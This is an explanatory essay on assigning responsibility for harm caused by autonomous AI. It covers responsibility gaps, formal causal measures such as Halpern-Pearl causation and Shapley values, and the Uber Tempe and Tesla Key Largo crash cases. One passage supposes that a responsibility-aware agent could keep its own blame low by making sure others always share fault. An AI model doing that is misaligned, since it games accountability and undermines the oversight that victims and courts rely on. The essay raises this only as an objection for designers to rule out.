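# Where explainability, formal verification and auditing fall short in assigning responsibility for autonomous AI

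## What it takes to say who is responsible

An autonomous AI system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each step. Examples include self-driving cars, surgical robots, crewless ships and software agents that operate a computer for a user. When such a system causes harm, victims want compensation, prosecutors may want a conviction, and engineers want to stop it happening again. All of them need to know who is responsible and for what.

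It is often easy to say who is responsible for harm done with an ordinary tool. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is harder with autonomous AI. Engineers train these systems on data instead of writing down every instruction, so nobody has a complete statement of what the system will do, and the system then acts in the world directly. Many people also shape the result, from data scientists and managers to regulators and the person in the driver's seat, so it is hard to trace the harm fairly to any one of them. Ethicists call this the "problem of many hands".

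Researchers offer three kinds of technical method to help assign responsibility. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a given output. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets its specification, the exact statement of what the system must or must not do. An audit is an examination, ideally by an independent party, of a system, its records or its makers against stated criteria. "Responsible" has several meanings, and how much each method helps depends on which one is meant.

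### Four senses of one word

Porter and colleagues adapt a classification of responsibility by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. If a warehouse robot runs over a worker's foot, the robot is causally responsible, and the wet floor and the engineer who set the robot's top speed may be too. To be responsible in this sense, something only has to be a cause, not the main one.

Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. The robot has the task of carrying boxes, and the site manager has a legal duty to keep people out of its lane. Legal responsibility is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay. In a claim for negligence, the commonest route in common-law countries, the injured worker must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and by the breach caused a harm that falls within the scope of the duty. A crime usually needs forbidden conduct together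 with intention, recklessness or knowledge. (Some rules of strict liability drop the need to show fault.)

A person is morally responsible for an event only if they caused it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and were in a position to foresee the consequences. Others may then rightly blame a person who also fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care.

On this account, an AI system can be a cause and have tasks, but nothing more. No legal system recognises it as a person, and Porter and colleagues add that it cannot choose to act otherwise. Causation is necessary for liability and moral responsibility, but far from sufficient. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, cite the stock case of a child who kills her father while playing with a pistol. She caused his death, but she may not have known what a pistol does,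 and few people would blame her.

The same paper distinguishes responsibility for future tasks from responsibility for past harm. When two friends plan a picnic, Alice might be responsible for transport and Bob for food, meaning only that each has a task to do. If the food never arrives, people will ask Bob to account for it. Assigning a task in advance largely determines who will be blamed afterwards, so the tasks need careful scrutiny. A carmaker can give the driver the job of taking over the instant the software fails, but Porter and colleagues point out that no human can do this, and a role that nobody can perform is a poor basis for blaming the person who held it.

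### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), started from the view, shared by most accounts, that a responsible person has control over what happens and knows the relevant facts. For ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who has control. The manufacturer specifies what the device will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the consequences. If the device departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

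Machines that learn in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to steer. It drives into a hole, though the operator gave no such command. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and free of errors, and that the rover chose its route using data it gathered after landing. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves its battery, and it injures a small child while running around the apartment. Matthias argues that in such cases nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to take responsibility for them. Society can give up machines of this kind, which he thinks is unrealistic, or it can face a responsibility gap, in which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for being held responsible for a harm.

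Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one gap of four:

- In a culpability gap, nobody is fairly to blame. An automated car crashes, and no individual could have predicted or prevented it.
- In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain their own conduct to each other, like a doctor who cannot give a patient the reasons behind a diagnosis that came from software.
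- In a public accountability gap, a citizen cannot get an explanation from a public agency, perhaps because a private contractor wrote the system and will not disclose how it works.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who build or use AI are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or the motivation to fulfil it.

They also deny that learning machines created the problem. Bureaucracies and corporations were producing harms without culprits long before.

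Some philosophers think there is little to worry about. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's version of this view, which compares AI to bridges that collapse with no one at fault. People accept such collapses if the builders took all reasonable precautions, and Simpson and Müller think people can accept the same for AI once the risk is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to begging the question. Standards of reasonable care are settled for bridges, but the dispute is about what counts as reasonable care in designing a system whose behaviour emerges from training.

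Another reply is that people and firms always remain answerable. Porter and colleagues hold that liability and moral responsibility must trace back to the individuals and institutions around the system, unless we accept that no one is responsible. This is convincing for firms, because the law treats a company as a person with duties, and a company can answer for its decision to sell a learning machine even if it could not foresee a particular action the machine took. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that a maker of self-adjusting elevators might be responsible for selling them without a proper warning.

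The reply is weaker for individuals. Porter and colleagues' own conditions for moral responsibility include control and foresight, and in a large organisation nobody may have had enough of either. Insisting that someone must be responsible also risks placing the responsibility on whoever was closest to the harm. Porter and colleagues describe "liability sinks", such as a clinician who follows a wrong recommendation from a diagnostic tool and bears the whole liability, partly because the clinician is the easiest person to sue. So even if somebody is always answerable, finding out who that should be takes evidence.

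### Five questions

The conditions above turn into five questions, which serve as the test for every case from here on.

1. *Who did what?* This covers the acts and omissions of the machine and of the people around it, in order.
2. *Would the outcome have differed* if one of them had acted otherwise?
3. *What could each party have known* at the time?
4. *What duty did each have*, under law, contract, professional standards or ordinary morality?
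5. *Can an opposing party trust the record* from which the other answers come?

The first two are about causation. The third is about what a party could have known, not just what it did know. *Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that turns right at an intersection and hits a pedestrian whom a building had hidden from its sensors. The car had no information that turning right was dangerous, but it might have been able to ask another car or a camera on the building. If so, its lack of information is a weaker excuse, and it matters who decided that the car would not ask.

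Duty matters for a similar reason. In the same example, the car could have avoided the pedestrian by running off the road, but a traffic law might have forbidden that. Dastani and Yazdanpanah draw on a philosophical account by Braham and van Hees, in which an agent is responsible only if it had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Whether an illegal manoeuvre counts as a reasonable opportunity depends on which rules applied and how much weight they carry.

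The fifth question comes from how disputes work in practice and has no counterpart in moral philosophy. Yazdanpanah and colleagues observe that after a crash between autonomous vehicles, the main evidence will be log files in the vehicles and in the cloud. The manufacturer, which may also be the defendant, will often control those files, so an injured cyclist's lawyer has good reason to ask whether the log is complete and whether anyone could have altered it.

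### What each method takes in and puts out

The three kinds of method start from different materials, and their makers intend them for different questions.

| Method | Takes in | Puts out | Questions it should help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A system and one of its outputs | An account of the factors behind that output | Who did what; would the outcome have differed; what could each party have known |
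| Formal verification | A model of a system and a specification | A proof for every case the model covers, or a case that violates the specification | Would the outcome have differed; what duty did each have |
| Audit | A system, its records or its makers, and stated criteria | Findings on how far they meet the criteria | What could each party have known; what duty did each have; can an opposing party trust the record |

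Explanations describe how an AI system produced its output. If a car braked late because it mistook a cyclist for a shadow, a good explanation shows this, and investigators can then ask whether a correct classification would have prevented the crash. Explanations also help establish what people could have known, since an engineer who had seen them during testing could have known of the weakness. All this assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that actually produced the output. Even a faithful explanation leaves out most of the people involved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "technical solutionism", the belief that better AI techniques alone will close responsibility gaps, because some of the causes are psychological, social or political.

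Formal verification is mostly used before any harm occurs, but it can also help afterwards. Yazdanpanah and colleagues want investigators to check first whether the system violated a rule and whether it could have avoided doing so, given its limits and the uncertainty around it, and only then to assign responsibility. That order is sensible, but the specification limits what the check can establish, since a system can fully satisfy a badly written specification and still hurt somebody.

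Of the three methods, auditing reveals the most about the organisation. An auditor can read test reports and interview staff, and an audit report that a manager received in March is good evidence of what the firm could have known in June. Independence makes an audit useful to the opposing party in a dispute, who has little reason to trust one by the firm's own staff.

### One failure and several measures

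Even if the evidence is perfect and everyone agrees on what happened, we still have to work out how much each party contributed. Several formal measures of contribution exist, but they can give different answers in very simple cases.

Suppose a factory machine makes an emergency stop only if controller A and at least one of two sensors, B and C, act. In logical notation, it stops when A ∧ (B ∨ C) is true. A different company supplied each of the three parts. One day all three fail, and the machine keeps running and injures a worker.

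Courts routinely ask whether an act or omission was a but-for cause, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. Had A acted, both sensors would still have been silent and the machine would have kept running. Had B or C acted, there would still have been no controller to stop the machine. None of the three failures is a but-for cause of the injury, so each company can truthfully tell the court that its own failure made no difference.

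Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the concept of an actual cause to deal with such cases. It applies to a particular event, even one with several sufficient causes. Their original version allows one to imagine a change elsewhere before running the but-for test, provided that the harm still occurs as long as the party in question fails. If B had worked, A's failure would have decided the outcome, so A is an actual cause. If A had worked instead, B's failure would have decided it, and so would C's, so B and C are actual causes too.

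Halpern (2015) tightened the rule in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. The new version allows other parts of the story to be held fixed only as they actually were. Under this rule, no single failure is a cause by itself, but two pairs are: "A and B failed" and "A and C failed". If both companies in either pair had acted, the machine would have stopped. B and C do not form such a pair, because the machine would not have stopped without A. Each company's failure is therefore *part* of a cause, and A's is part of both.

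Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to argue that any one definition is right, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. Still, *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) counts only three of Halpern's examples in which the modified definition and its immediate predecessor disagree, if one treats part of a cause as a cause. Porter and colleagues prefer another test, from legal scholarship, on which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Here A's failure suffices by itself, while B's and C's suffice only together, so all three again count as causes.

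*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the fewest other changes needed before that party's act decides the outcome. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's six voters has degree 1.

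For the machine:

- A's failure becomes decisive once one sensor works. That is one change, so k = 1 and the degree is 1/(1+1) = 1/2.
- B's failure becomes decisive once A works, with C still silent. Again k = 1, and the degree is 1/2.
- C is in the same position as B, and its degree is 1/2.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a result among parties by giving each its average contribution across all the orders in which they could join. Here the result is a successful stop, worth 1. All three parts start dead and come on one at a time. In each order, exactly one part turns a machine that cannot stop into one that can.

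| Order of switching on | Part that completes the stop |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the stop in four of the six orders, B in one and C in one, so the Shapley values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. We get the same values if we start with a working machine, break the parts one at a time and note which failure makes a stop impossible. According to *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, this rule is the only one that satisfies three axioms: the shares add up to the whole, and parties who contribute nothing get nothing; relabelling the parties only relabels their shares; and when two games are added together, the shares add too.

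Suppose a court awards the worker $600,000. The facts are undisputed, but what each company owes depends on the rule for dividing the award. If only companies that were but-for causes must pay, none of them owes anything. If the companies pay in proportion to their degrees of responsibility, each owes $200,000. If they pay in proportion to their Shapley values, A's supplier owes $400,000 and the other two owe $100,000 each.

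The disagreement is about fairness. Equal shares fit the view that each company was one repair away from being able to prevent the injury. The Shapley shares fit the view that more depended on A, because A had no backup while the sensors covered for each other. Both views are reasonable, and further calculation won't settle which to adopt. Someone has to choose the measure, and that choice is already part of the judgement about who should pay.

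The result also depends on a second choice, how to model the situation. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, a survey addressed partly to lawyers, Halpern (2018) stresses that every verdict is relative to a model and that there is not necessarily a right model. In the machine above, the controller, A, failed independently of the sensors, B and C. Suppose instead that A was working and would act whenever a sensor sent it a signal. The log would be identical, showing that none of the three parts acted. But had B acted, A would have acted too and the machine would have stopped. B is therefore a but-for cause with degree of responsibility 1, and so is C. A, which was the largest contributor by Shapley value under the first model, is not even part of a cause under Halpern's modified definition. Halpern considers this sensitivity an advantage because it focuses the argument on the right question,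 which model better describes the world. That seems right, although in a lawsuit the party that knows the wiring best may also have the most to gain from a particular model of it.

None of these measures accounts for what anyone knew or what duties they had. Chockler and Halpern treat knowledge separately through blame, which they define as the degree of responsibility a party could expect given what it believed when it acted. They explicitly exclude intentions and alternative courses of action. At best, these measures address only the second of the five questions.

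### The case for explicit responsibility reasoning

Yazdanpanah and colleagues think that measures of this sort should play a much larger role than they do now. Their position paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. They argue that AI systems, and the people who design, monitor and govern them, should be able to represent and reason about responsibility explicitly, both for future tasks and for past harms.

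For future tasks, the degree of responsibility helps show how resilient a system is. If only one agent in a software team can update a certain record, it bears full responsibility for the task, and no other agent can step in when it fails. Giving the task to two agents lowers each one's degree of responsibility and makes the team more resilient but somewhat less efficient. In the factory example, when all three parts act and the machine stops, A has degree 1 for the stop and each sensor has 1/2. An engineer who calculated this before the accident would have seen that A needed a backup. After the accident, when all three parts have failed, the same formula gives each part 1/2 and no longer singles out A. This suggests that the degree of responsibility may be more useful to designers than to judges.

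For harms that have already happened, Yazdanpanah and colleagues start from what they call responsibility voids, where a group is plainly responsible but each member's share is unclear. For example, one enemy poisons a traveller's water canteen, another empties it, and the traveller dies of thirst in the desert. He would have died even if either enemy had held back, so on the but-for test neither caused the death. Yazdanpanah and colleagues conclude that courts will need tools for working out each member's degree of responsibility from the group's, especially for mixed teams such as surgeons working with semi-autonomous robots. Among the earlier attempts, *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) defines blame for a group and a way to apportion it to the members.

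The canteen case is less of a responsibility void than it seems. A model that distinguishes death by thirst from death by poison identifies the enemy who emptied the canteen as the actual cause, since the traveller died of thirst. But it also implies that the poisoner caused nothing, which many people will find hard to accept, so here again the formal result doesn't settle the disagreement.

The practical proposal is to use formal reasoning about responsibility to identify the minimum that a system needs to record, since recording every action and message in a fleet of vehicles would be wasteful. Software would then analyse the records and help decide who is sanctionable and to what extent. The proposal is not meant to automate the judiciary fully, and Dastani and Yazdanpanah likewise leave the final assignment of responsibility to the courts. But the software has to use a method rooted in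 "the normative theory that the legal authorities are using", and the example of the factory machine shows how much that requirement assumes.

The research agenda has three themes. The first is agents that consider their own prospective responsibility when they choose an action. A car, for example, would weigh a quicker arrival against the harm it might be held responsible for. The second is reasoning under conflicting norms, as when a car carrying a passenger who urgently needs a doctor must either break the speed limit or risk arriving late. The third is combining learning with logical reasoning, because both the agent and whoever judges it will have incomplete information.

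A responsibility-aware agent that aims to keep its own degree of responsibility low could act more carefully, but it could also make sure that it is never the only one at fault. The second strategy could work under Chockler and Halpern's formula because a party's degree falls as more parties join in, as the 11–0 vote shows. The paper does not address this objection, but a designer would want to rule out the strategy before giving such an agent anything important to do.

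Beckers's *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) gives a formal definition of responsibility, with one condition for causation and one for what the agent was aware of, and extends it to degrees of responsibility. Masood and Ahmed's *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (2025) reviews explainable AI and formal verification, among other methods, as ways to clarify responsibility. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) builds on Halpern's modified definition to produce explanations. In March 2024, a week-long seminar in Germany brought together specialists in causality, machine learning and verification to start a framework that combines quantified responsibility with verified correctness. The seminar's report, Belle, Chockler and colleagues' *Trustworthiness and Responsibility in AI* (2024), lists among its open questions which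 tools could identify the faulty component after a system violates its specification, and what frameworks people need to reason about blame and responsibility in AI systems.

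## Two fatal crashes and their records: Tempe 2018 and Key Largo 2019

In the factory example, everyone argued only about how to divide the award, but real cases rarely start from agreed facts. After a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, federal investigators explained almost every step of what the car's software did, but nobody ever put exact percentages on responsibility. A jury did so for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, although the victims' side and the carmaker disagreed about whether the carmaker had some of the crucial data.

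### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software. The software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

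The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of what the radar and the lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detected and how the software interpreted it. The car was travelling at about 44 mph.

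| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | None yet | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No predicted path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted to stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted to stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted to travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Prediction alternates too |
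| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted to stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around; the software holds back braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
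| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the wheel; the car is doing 39 mph |

Two design decisions explain most of this. First, whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions and treated it as new. The software assumed no destination for an unknown object, so it predicted that the object would stay still, while it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. It therefore treated Herzberg, who was walking across the road, as a series of new objects that were either standing still or moving parallel to the car. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

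Uber had also restricted emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of what the car could manage, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, and it did not alert the driver during that time. It then braked up to its limit only if that would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, leaving the rest to the driver.

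This is about as good an explanation of an autonomous system's behaviour as one could hope for, but it does not fully explain why the perception software kept reclassifying the pedestrian. The NTSB notes that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers and that identifying objects is hard for any such system, but it does not trace the individual labels to their causes. Even without that detail, it is clear why the car failed to brake.

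### Too many causes

The same investigation produced unusually good evidence about what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

- An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. Until about two seconds before impact, full braking would still have stopped the car in time.
- The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph.
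- Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018, which no longer forgot an object's history. That version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash.
- Herzberg could have used the crosswalk 380 feet away. State law required her to give way, and the board thought that methamphetamine had possibly impaired her judgement.

The simulations warrant some caution because Volvo's assumed ideal sensors and each company was testing its own product. However, when Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a motorised dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

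If we accept these results, the driver's inattention, Uber's design choices and Herzberg's decision to cross were all but-for causes. Each therefore has the maximum degree of responsibility, 1, so the measure cannot distinguish between these contributors as it was meant to.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, because she was distracted by her phone, as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of drivers and its lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It also listed Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Causation alone doesn't justify ranking Vasquez's failure above Uber's, since better conduct by either would probably have prevented the crash.

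### What Uber and the driver knew, and what they owed

Uber had plenty of warning about both failures that combined that night. Its safety drivers regularly met jaywalkers, and it trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, but its software could not properly anticipate jaywalkers. Uber also knew that safety drivers used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its in-car cameras caught 18 of them, and it fired nine and retrained the others. But supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. In autumn 2017 Uber had also gone from two people per car to one, which removed the colleague most likely to notice a driver using a phone.

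Vasquez knew that Uber banned phones at the wheel. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads that evening, once for 26.5 seconds.

Vasquez and Uber differed more in their duties than in what they knew. Vasquez had a specific instruction to watch the road, and an Arizona statute forbids drivers to watch television. Uber had a general duty of care, but few rules specified how to test an experimental car safely. There were no federal safety standards for automated driving systems, and submitting a safety self-assessment to the federal regulator was voluntary. Arizona did not require an application from companies that tested with a person in the car. It is much easier to show that somebody broke a clear rule than that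 a company fell short of an unwritten standard.

### Why the explanation did not settle the matter

The decision on criminal charges against Uber came in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report explaining the crash in November. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons.

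Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from an Arizona law journal. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) quotes the prosecutor, who told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame, and that a crash was bound to happen once the company put her in the car alone.

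No court ever decided how much of the blame was Uber's. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019), so there was no civil trial between them. Vasquez's plea meant there was no criminal trial either, and a criminal court would only have decided whether she was guilty, not how to divide the blame among everyone involved. The NTSB had the best explanation of the crash, but it does not assign fault because its job is to prevent future accidents, and federal law bars parties from using its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

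What Vasquez was looking at instead of the road also stayed in dispute, despite the very detailed record of the machine. Streaming records show that her account was playing a television show throughout the drive, and the camera shows her looking down, but the phone was out of the camera's view. She first told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. In 2023 her lawyers told NHPR and the court that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone on her knee, which was showing a messaging program that Uber employees used. If that is true, she was still not watching the road, but Uber's working practices look much worse.

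The video of the road was misleading too. Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found visibility considerably better than the footage suggests, and calculated that Vasquez had a clear line of sight for at least 5.6 seconds. Polk had similar doubts and recommended an expert analysis of what the driver should have been able to see.

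### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish saw Tempe as an example of a wider pattern. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is designed to crumple in a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even though that person had only limited control over the technology.

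One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and headlines blamed human error. But no instrument in the control room directly showed the cooling water level, and managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters for weeks. Elish thinks this kind of blame is most likely to take hold soon after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated properly. In Tempe, the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges.

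Vasquez doesn't fit the description perfectly. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs with bad information, whereas Vasquez could see the road, had working brakes and broke a rule she knew about. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect a person to respond instantly when the software fails, but Vasquez would not have needed to respond instantly if she had been watching the road.

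People are reliably bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, which supports Elish's argument. The NTSB reviewed research from aviation, shipping and industry and concluded that the better the automation, the more likely its operator is to miss a failure. It called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of this. The job was therefore possible at any given moment but hard to keep up for a whole shift, and Uber had removed most of the safeguards for when attention lapsed.

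This makes Uber more blameworthy but does little to excuse Vasquez, who was streaming a show and hadn't merely lost focus. Moral blame is not a fixed quantity, so Uber can deserve a great deal of it without Vasquez deserving any less. The unfairness that Elish's concept identifies lies in who faced punishment. Uber lost permission to test in Arizona and settled with the family, but prosecutors charged only Vasquez. Elish limits her argument to public perceptions of blame and does not offer a theory of legal liability.

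### A disputed record in Key Largo

Civil juries often have to divide responsibility into shares that add up to 100%. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed but relies on the driver to supervise. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone, bent to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. He crashed into an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured. Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court (*Benavides v. Tesla*).

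Data from the car helped Tesla by showing that McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding the cruise control he had set to 45 mph, according to CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Denies Tesla Motion for Summary Judgement in Wrongful Death Suit* (2025). McGee said the car gave him no visible or audible warning. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had malfunctioned, and the two sides disagreed about what it did, or should have done, after he overrode it.

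Other data were harder to get. *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, an Associated Press story in Lincoln Daily News, reports that Tesla repeatedly denied having key evidence. A forensic data expert hired by the plaintiffs then recovered it and showed that Tesla had had it all along. Families in other cases had already accused Tesla of being slow to hand over data, which the company denies. In Tempe, Uber gave investigators a comprehensive dataset, and they could check the car's movements against Volvo's separate recorders. The Key Largo plaintiffs had to find and pay for their own expert. Not every victim can do that, which is one argument for legal duties to disclose evidence.

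Even a complete log would not have shown what a better-designed car would have done. Determining that takes expert judgement, and the opposing side can challenge the experts. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* addressed Tesla's requests to end the case before trial and to exclude three of the plaintiffs' experts, Moore, Cummings and Pettingill.

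In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to a jury. Stempel (2025), in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, reports that she found enough evidence that defects in Autopilot were a "substantial factor" in the injuries. McGee admitted that he was not driving safely, but she ruled that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also allowed a claim that Tesla had failed to warn drivers, partly because information about Autopilot's risks might be hard to find in the manual on the car's touchscreen.

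She dismissed the claim of a manufacturing defect, where a particular product departs from its intended design. The plaintiffs could still argue that the design itself was defective. Formal verification that a car meets its specification would therefore answer the manufacturing claim but not the design claim.

The five questions get rather different answers in the two cases.

| Question | Tempe | Key Largo |
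|---|---|---|
| Who did what? | Known to a fraction of a second for the car; which phone the driver was looking at is disputed | Speed and accelerator use known; Autopilot's part disputed |
| Would the outcome have differed? | Probably, if either the driver or Uber had acted otherwise | Yes for the driver; for Tesla, the judge left it to the jury |
| What could each party have known? | Uber knew of jaywalkers and of drivers using phones; Vasquez knew the phone ban | McGee knew he was not watching the road; jurors had to weigh what Tesla knew of the danger |
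| What duty did each have? | Explicit for the driver, mostly general for Uber | Safe driving for McGee; sound design and adequate warnings for Tesla, with the extent contested on appeal |
| Can an opposing party trust the record? | Largely, because an independent agency cross-checked it | Not on Tesla's word; the plaintiffs needed their own expert |

### Where 33% comes from

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The Express Tribune (2025) reports compensatory damages of $129 million, of which Tesla owed its 33%, about $42.6 million. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share under this verdict. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which brought the company's bill to about $243 million. (Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the compensatory awards as $19.5 million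 to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. Those two sums add up to Tesla's share of the damages, not to the full amount.)

By comparison, the result under a causal measure depends on whether a better Autopilot would have prevented the crash. If it would have, as the plaintiffs argued, then McGee's inattention and Tesla's design were both but-for causes, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The Shapley value gives each one half, because whichever failure comes second completes the conditions for the crash. If no feasible Autopilot could have helped while McGee was pressing the accelerator, then Tesla's design was not a cause, and its share is zero.

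Shapley values can also come very close to the jury's figures. McGee looked away and pressed the accelerator. If the crash required both of these failures as well as Tesla's, each of the three has a Shapley value of one third, so McGee's share is two thirds and Tesla's is one third.

| Method | McGee | Tesla | Tesla's part of $129 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | 67% | 33% | $42.6 million |
| Shapley value, one failure each | 1/2 | 1/2 | $64.5 million |
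| Shapley value, McGee's two acts counted separately | 2/3 | 1/3 | $43 million |
| Shapley value, if no feasible Autopilot could have helped | 1 | 0 | $0 |

The match means little, because there is no reason to think the jurors reasoned this way. We could just as easily split Tesla's conduct into a failure to warn and a failure to brake, which would bring the shares back to one half each. The axioms behind the Shapley value do not determine how finely to divide a person's behaviour into separate acts. Tens of millions of dollars would depend on that choice, and it is hard to see how an expert witness could defend one way of counting as correct.

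The jury also heard evidence that a causal measure leaves out, including how carelessly McGee drove, what he expected of Autopilot and how well Tesla had warned him. A causal measure would give the same result for a driver whom Tesla had misled and a driver who understood the risks. The fact that the victims were bystanders may also have mattered. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the jury in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash cleared Tesla. The person suing in that case was the driver, who had been drinking.

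Punitive damages, which make up more than four fifths of what Tesla owes, are even further removed from causation. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), jurors had to weigh how much Tesla knew about the danger, how badly it had behaved and how much money it had, and they could not choose a sum that would ruin the company. A defendant's wealth has no place in a model of what caused a crash.

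Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports Tesla and objects to what it regards as a new duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no legal basis, in part because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That reason seems weak, because someone can bear a third of the fault for an accident and still have shown conscious disregard for other people's lives.

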